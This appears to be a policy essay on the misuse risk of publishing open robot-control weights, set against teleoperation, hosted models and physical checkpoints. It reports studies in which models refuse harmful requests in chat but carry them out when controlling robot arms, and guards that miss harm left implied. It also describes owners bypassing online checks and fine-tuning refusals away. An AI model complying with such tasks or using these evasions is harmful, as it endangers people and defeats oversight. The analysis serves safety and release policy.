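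Current robots have only some of the necessary dexterity. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, including liquid pipetting, but the report gives no separate success rate for pipetting. Skills are improving unevenly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. For the previous generation, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 40% for a task with a ziplock bag. At rates like these, a procedure with dozens of delicate steps would fail almost every time.

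In a laboratory, however, two of the usual barriers matter less. The robot doesn't have to reach a victim, so the site access premise doesn't apply. Its owner can also arrange and light the room and leave it undisturbed, and robots work best in those conditions. Two other limits remain. Scripted machines that dispense liquids have existed for a long time, so a policy helps only with tasks that a fixed program couldn't do. Dangerous work also needs dangerous materials, which downloading the weights doesn't provide. The screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Palma's essay for Hugging Face praises, works equally well whether a person or a robot would have used the DNA.

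### Whether one gain is enough

The invented example can show whether a single gain is enough to overturn the argument. The figures for hardware and site access stay the same, as does teleoperation's overall figure of 0.063. Easier transfer to a new robot body raises the policy's integration figure, and better performance in unfamiliar places raises its execution figure.

| Gain | Integration | Execution | Policy succeeds | Risk added per attempt |
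|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Unseen places only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0135 | 0 |
| New bodies only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1215 | 0.0585 |

A policy becomes the better choice when its integration and execution figures multiply to more than teleoperation's 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, as they do when each is about 0.65. Moderate improvements in both figures can therefore be enough when a very large improvement in only one is not. An assessor who checks each gain separately could conclude every time that nothing has changed.

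One person also can't run more robots until the robots can do long tasks without supervision. If an attacker could obtain and place eleven robots, both gains from the table would bring the expected number of injuries to 11 × 0.1215 = 1.3, compared with 0.063 for a single teleoperated attempt. This combination has the largest effect because it multiplies the risk, while the others only add to it.

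Skilled manual work comes closest to being sufficient on its own. A person who lacks the skill may have almost no chance of succeeding without the robot, so even an unreliable policy could add risk if the possible harm were severe enough. But any realistic procedure is long, so the robot would also need to be able to complete long tasks, or someone would have to stay and correct it.

The baseline will also improve as policies do. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) covers an experiment with eight tasks on a two-armed robot with three cameras. Claude wrote the control programs beforehand and played no part in the trials. If ordinary people can get programs like these written for them, scripted control becomes a far better substitute for a published policy.

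General models that steer the robot directly also raise the baseline. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had GPT-6 Astra choose a real two-armed robot's movements from camera images. The model succeeded 90% of the time and cost about $5 per episode, while conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time. The test comes from Toloka, a company that sells services to AI developers, but its results are consistent with those of Apple's much larger test. An open policy has to outperform both these methods and a person with a joystick before its release adds any misuse risk.

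### How far open models trail closed ones

A gain in a closed model matters for published weights only once an open model has it too. For some policies the delay is very short. Xiaomi published the weights of Xiaomi Robotics 1 within weeks of introducing the model, and Runway took about two months with Praxis-1. *Xiaomi Robotics 1* reports a success rate of 57.6% on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark where the previous best was 46.6%.

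Other developers hold back their best work for longer. Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 a year after π0.5, so a user with only π0.5 has a design at least a year behind the company's own. Google DeepMind limits its newest policies to partners. Neither π0.7 nor Gemini Robotics 2.5 appears on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard, so outsiders can't tell how many points ahead these policies are.

Bagherieh and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they ran 13 general models through the same program on the same tasks. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, succeeded in 64.9% of attempts, and the best closed model in 85.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model that Anthropic released a year earlier, in November 2025, reached only 35.2%, so on this test open models lag closed ones by less than a year. The open model also outscored every specialised robot policy on the leaderboard,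 so the most capable open controller of a robot arm may now be a general model.

Open models can also perform better by using notes and code written by closed ones. Bagherieh and colleagues had AMP1 keep a folder of notes and code from its practice on two-armed tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next succeeded 19.3% of the time with its own folder and 45.4% with the one Claude Opus 5.5 had written. Anyone could copy these files, so the results of a closed model's practice can spread even if its weights are never released.

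The evidence fits open policies lagging closed ones by anywhere from a few weeks to about a year, but the strongest closed policies haven't taken the same tests as the open ones. Once a closed robot works reliably in unfamiliar homes, an open version will probably follow within about a year. Developers and regulators would have roughly that long to run the tests that nobody has yet run in real buildings.

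## What withholding the weights would prevent

If an open policy usually catches up with a closed one within about a year, a developer that withholds its weights mostly gains time. How much harm this prevents depends on what the developer can do with a closed policy that it can't do with a published one, and on what attackers would use instead. Some risk would remain, because people can misuse closed policies too.

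### What the developer still controls

A developer that runs a policy on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use, suspend accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a replacement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a chatbot model, but went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

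OpenAI has also cut off someone who connected its model to a weapon. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a home-made device that aimed and fired a rifle on spoken commands, which OpenAI's hosted service interpreted. OpenAI told Futurism that it had noticed the violation before the magazine asked about it. The suspension disabled the part that interpreted speech, but the developer kept the rifle and motors and could look for an open model to replace it. The violation was also easier to detect because a video of the device had gone viral, and few attackers would publicize their work that way.

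Many robots run their models on board, which makes them harder to supervise from a server. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* presents a closed VLA that runs this way. The company may never see the instructions given to such a robot, and it can update the model only if the owner lets the robot connect. The weights are also stored in the customer's machine, where a skilled person might copy them. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that, for an earlier on-board model, an online service checks the meaning of requests while the robot's own controllers handle physical safety. An owner who managed to run the model without the online service would avoid the checks on meaning.

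### Whether a hosted model would refuse

General models can now control robots, and their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the refusals persist when the same models control a robot. Seven leading models were given five unsafe tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or stabbing a doll beside a loaf of bread. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot's grippers from camera images. Six of the models then controlled a real two-armed robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, never refused on the real robot.

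Some of this was due to poor object recognition. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll, so it had no basis for refusing to stab it. But when told what the objects were, the models still refused only 18% of the time in simulation. Each task had only one wording, so the exact rates may not carry over to other requests. Developers may also close the gap with better training, and the improvement would reach all of a hosted model's users at once. At present, though, an attacker who lost access to open policies could use a hosted general model, which usually wouldn't refuse.

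Published VLAs can't refuse, because they output only movements. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave π0.5 ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation and added a reason to every instruction. One instruction was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog ill. π0.5 completed 97% of the tasks when the reason was harmless and 95 to 97% when it was harmful.

A company that hosts such a policy could screen instructions with a separate program, called a guard. Karne and Balaji tested three guards, which flagged 92 to 98% of instructions that stated the harm outright but at most 6% of those that only implied it. Human readers recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases. When the harm was implied, 87 to 95% of runs ended with the task done and no flag raised. Stricter settings reduced that share, but getting it below 50% for most guards meant accepting false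 alarms on about a tenth of harmless instructions.

A malicious user can also leave out the reason. "Put the mug on the tray" is the same sentence whether the tray is on a table or on somebody's lap. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm in harmful text is in the text itself, whereas the harm in an action depends on whether the user had the authority to order it, which the model can't tell from its inputs. The paper therefore recommends enforcing limits at the point where the action takes effect. A hotel could do this with its lifts and doors. This helps less against someone who uses their own robot in their own kitchen to hurt a guest, because the robot's owner sets the limits.

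Monitoring could still pick up patterns that aren't visible in any single instruction, such as one account starting eleven robots in a building where it has never been used before. This would matter because a policy's clearest advantage over teleoperation is in running many robots. But the company would have to receive data from inside people's homes. In the essay for Hugging Face, Palma points out that a robot vacuum maps the floor plan and a care robot watches an elderly relative, and objects to sending this data to corporate databases by default.

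### Safeguards against useful force

A company could make its model more cautious, but a robot that won't use force on people can't help them out of bed either. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) measured this loss of helpfulness in three hosted models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini.

Each model received a picture of a scene, with the gripper's orientation drawn on it, and had to plan a push and twist for the robot to apply. Three tasks were harmful (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man, strangling a neck) and three were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision, massaging a neck). Xie and colleagues wrote five prompts of varying complexity and used each with and without a safeguard, which consisted of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being and an instruction to stop if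 the model might break it. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 1,800 queries. They counted a plan as harmful or helpful if its force was above 5 on a unitless scale.

A smaller test used 360 queries about how hard to grip a wrist or neck in four helpful and two harmful tasks. In this test, any force above zero counted.

| Test | Harmful plans, without and with safeguard | Helpful plans, without and with safeguard |
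|---|---|---|
| Push and twist | 53%, 19% | 50%, 38–39% |
| Grip | 67%, 1.7% | 91%, 45% |

The safeguard reduced both helpful and harmful plans in both tests, and in the grip test it halved the number of helpful ones. But its effect varied greatly between models. Claude planned no harmful grips even without it, so the safeguard's only effect on Claude in this test was to cut helpful grips from 73% to zero. GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful grips and must have given up nearly all its harmful ones, because the 1.7% is a single harmful plan out of 60 from the three models together. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how well a model can distinguish helpful plans from harmful ones, and later models may do better.

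No robot carried out any of these plans, and a model might reasonably refuse to perform surgery with scissors. Xie and colleagues also deliberately chose a simple safeguard. Their concern about elderly care is still fair, because much of that work is moving and pressing on bodies that are easily hurt.

Training can apparently prevent dangerous actions better than a paragraph in the prompt. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of scenes that need the same motion but differ in danger, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. When they fine-tuned four open policies on only the safe tasks, the policies also got better at the dangerous ones. They then added recordings to the training data in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and backs away. On a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin for the baby, π0's success at dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. Its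 success at safe tasks was 46.0% before and 47.4% after.

In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that looked or sounded nearly alike. The method also needs some sign of danger in the scene or the instruction. Within those limits, 0.4% is far better than any guard achieved on implied harm. Closed access would protect that result, whereas anyone who has a published policy can train the refusals away again. Casper and colleagues found that, in outside tests, even the best tamper-resistant language models resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. For now the loss is small, because the published policies have few refusals to remove.

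### When comparable weights are already public

Suppose two developers each have a policy good enough to raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.063 with teleoperation to 0.1215, as in the invented example with both gains. If one has already published, the other's decision to publish or withhold makes no difference to that chance. If neither has published, the first to do so adds 0.0585. Withholding therefore prevents the increase only if both developers do it.

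Real policies are seldom equally capable. Praxis-1 scores well above π0.5 on RoboLab-120, so if Runway had withheld the weights, people would have had to use a noticeably weaker policy. The substitution argument is therefore strong when a developer's policy trails the best open alternative but weak when it leads. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to general models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend the most intensive testing for releases that surpass the best closed models, and only light measures for those far behind. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

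A leading developer also can't expect to lead for long. In 2024 NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, judged that open models were likely to match closed ones within months or years. Withholding weights therefore prevents harm only until an equally good open model appears. If publishing a policy would lead to three extra injuries a year, and a rival will publish an equally good one in eight months, withholding it prevents two injuries. The delay does more good if someone uses it to prepare, for example by giving a building's robots electronic passes.

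### How small increases add up

The substitution argument becomes a problem when every developer uses it, because small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each seems acceptable by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection, though it accepts marginal risk as one way to assess open models.

If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over its previous level, together they multiply it by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63.

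| Release | Increase over the risk just before it | Increase over the risk with no releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

An assessor who rejects only releases that add more than 10% would approve all ten. The problem is that each release raises the baseline risk against which the assessor judges the next.

A baseline fixed at some past date avoids this but creates another error. Robots have become cheaper since 2024, and would have even if nobody had published a policy. In the invented example, the spread of robots alone tripled teleoperation's chance of success, and comparing with the old figure would wrongly attribute that whole increase to the weights. A better baseline is the present world, with its cheap robots and coding assistants, but without any of the series of releases. Nobody can observe that world, so the figure will be a rough estimate.

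This baseline suits a regulator, or a group of developers agreeing on a common rule, better than it suits a lone developer. With a limit of 20% on the total increase, a regulator or group would allow only the first three of the ten releases. If the tenth developer alone holds back, the other nine policies remain available and the total increase is 55% instead of 63%. That developer needs the moving baseline to see what its own decision changes, and ought to publish both figures. Tse and colleagues make a similar suggestion, asking developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold.

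The 63% figure applies only if every release improves on the last. Ten near copies of one policy would add about 5% in total. Two improvements can also add risk only when combined, as in the invented example, where they added none separately but 0.0585 together. If different developers publish them and users can combine them, the moving baseline assigns the entire increase to whoever published last.

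### Looking for a checkpoint

Palma argues that restricting information mostly hinders the people who study a problem. Palma would instead put controls at the physical step, as the screening of synthetic DNA orders does.

Physical controls have one great advantage over withholding weights because they also work against teleoperation and scripts. If a check on buyers halved the hardware figure in the invented example from 0.5 to 0.25, teleoperation's chance of success would fall from 0.063 to 0.0315, whereas withholding the clumsy policy would change nothing.

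It is hard to find a step at which suppliers could screen for robot misuse. A DNA supplier can compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones before making anything, but an order for a robot arm or a few motors contains no comparable information. Robots also last for years and can change hands, so a seller who checks the first buyer learns nothing about later ones. People can also lease robots, and an intruder can take over someone else's without buying one.

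The nearest equivalent is probably the sale of walking robots whose joints the owner can program. Few companies make them, and Unitree already sends buyers of its EDU versions to sales staff, who could ask for proof of identity and a stated purpose. These checks would cost little and might deter a cautious attacker, but they would not cover hobby arms or second-hand sales. For the gravest harms, the dangerous material is still the better checkpoint, and controls on it already exist.

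Righetti and Boulanin draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with gene synthesis. Gene synthesis customers identify themselves and state what an order is for, and Righetti and Boulanin propose asking the same of people who download high-risk robot code. Both uses of the analogy are reasonable up to a point, since weights are free to copy, like a publication, but also work without the buyer understanding them, like a product.

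### Between open and closed

Righetti and Boulanin list several degrees of openness, three of which would affect who can use a policy or what they can use it for. The entries below are judgements about robot policies.

| Option | What it could stop | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release, to larger and larger groups | Misuse and faults that appear while few people have the policy | Anything that appears after the last stage | Months of delay for most researchers |
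| Vetted access | Impulsive people, and strangers without credentials | Insiders and leaked copies | Hobbyists, students and small firms lose out |
| Reduced functions | Skills the developer leaves out | Users who train those skills back in | A less useful policy for everyone |

Google DeepMind limits its on-board models to vetted users. When it released the first in June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said a small group of trusted testers would help it understand how people used the model and how safe it was. Thirteen months later, it was still limiting the model's successor to trusted testers. For another model, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes a waiting list for early access. Z.AI went further toward open release with GLM-5.3, a general model. According to Tse and colleagues, security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered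 wider access through its servers, and finally it published the weights.

A release stage is useful only if someone looks for problems during it and the developer is prepared to stop the release. It is also more likely to reveal faults than misuse, because developers choose early testers they trust to behave well.

Vetted access to downloadable weights depends on every recipient keeping them safe. If 50 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, and a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping part of the network on its own servers, but then the robot has to contact those servers whenever it computes new movements. Casper and colleagues describe the resulting delay as a basic limitation of such designs. The delay would hurt a robot more than a chatbot.

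Releasing a model with reduced functions is the safeguard least suited to robots. Casper and colleagues report that leaving entire scientific fields out of a language model's training data can prevent it from learning them, but does little to prevent simpler tendencies. Pouring is not a field of knowledge, and a household robot that can't pour would be of little use. A developer could leave out support for humanoids or knives. But On-Device 2 adapts to an unfamiliar robot with fewer than 200 examples, and if open policies become as adaptable, users will restore most of what a developer removes.

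All three options would prevent some research. Karne and Balaji examined π0.5's internals to see whether it still represented harmful intent after robot training, and Chen and colleagues retrained π0 to refuse. Neither group could have done this through a company's server. Vetting would probably let a well-known university continue such work, along with the security testing that outsiders do. It would be harder on the people Palma has in mind, such as teachers, agricultural engineers and students at lesser-known institutions. Palma also warns that university programmes can no longer properly evaluate the systems they are supposed to teach, and compares a closed robotics paper to a press release.

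### A release can't be undone

A developer that withholds a policy's weights can still publish them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. Hosting sites can delete the file, which would deter casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can share it.

This matters mainly because users can improve a policy after its release by fine-tuning the weights and surrounding them with better software. Wang and colleagues more than doubled a policy's success on long jobs without changing its weights. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess an open model by the most a capable user could get out of it, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model.

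Suppose a policy seems harmless, but there is a 10% chance that somebody later finds an adaptation that leads to 20 injuries before newer policies make it obsolete. The expected harm is two injuries. If a six-month trial with a limited group would reveal half of such adaptations in time to stop the release, it would prevent one injury on average but delay the policy's benefits by six months. If the chance were only 1% and the policy were useful, the delay might not be worth it. If equally adaptable weights were already public, the trial would prevent none of these injuries.

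Developers can look for such adaptations before they publish. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. An equivalent test for a robot policy would give an outside team the weights, a few different robots and a month, to see how far the team could get with harmless stand-ins for the worrying tasks. The developer should decide beforehand which result would stop the release, because the launch date will probably be public by the time the team reports, which would make stopping harder.
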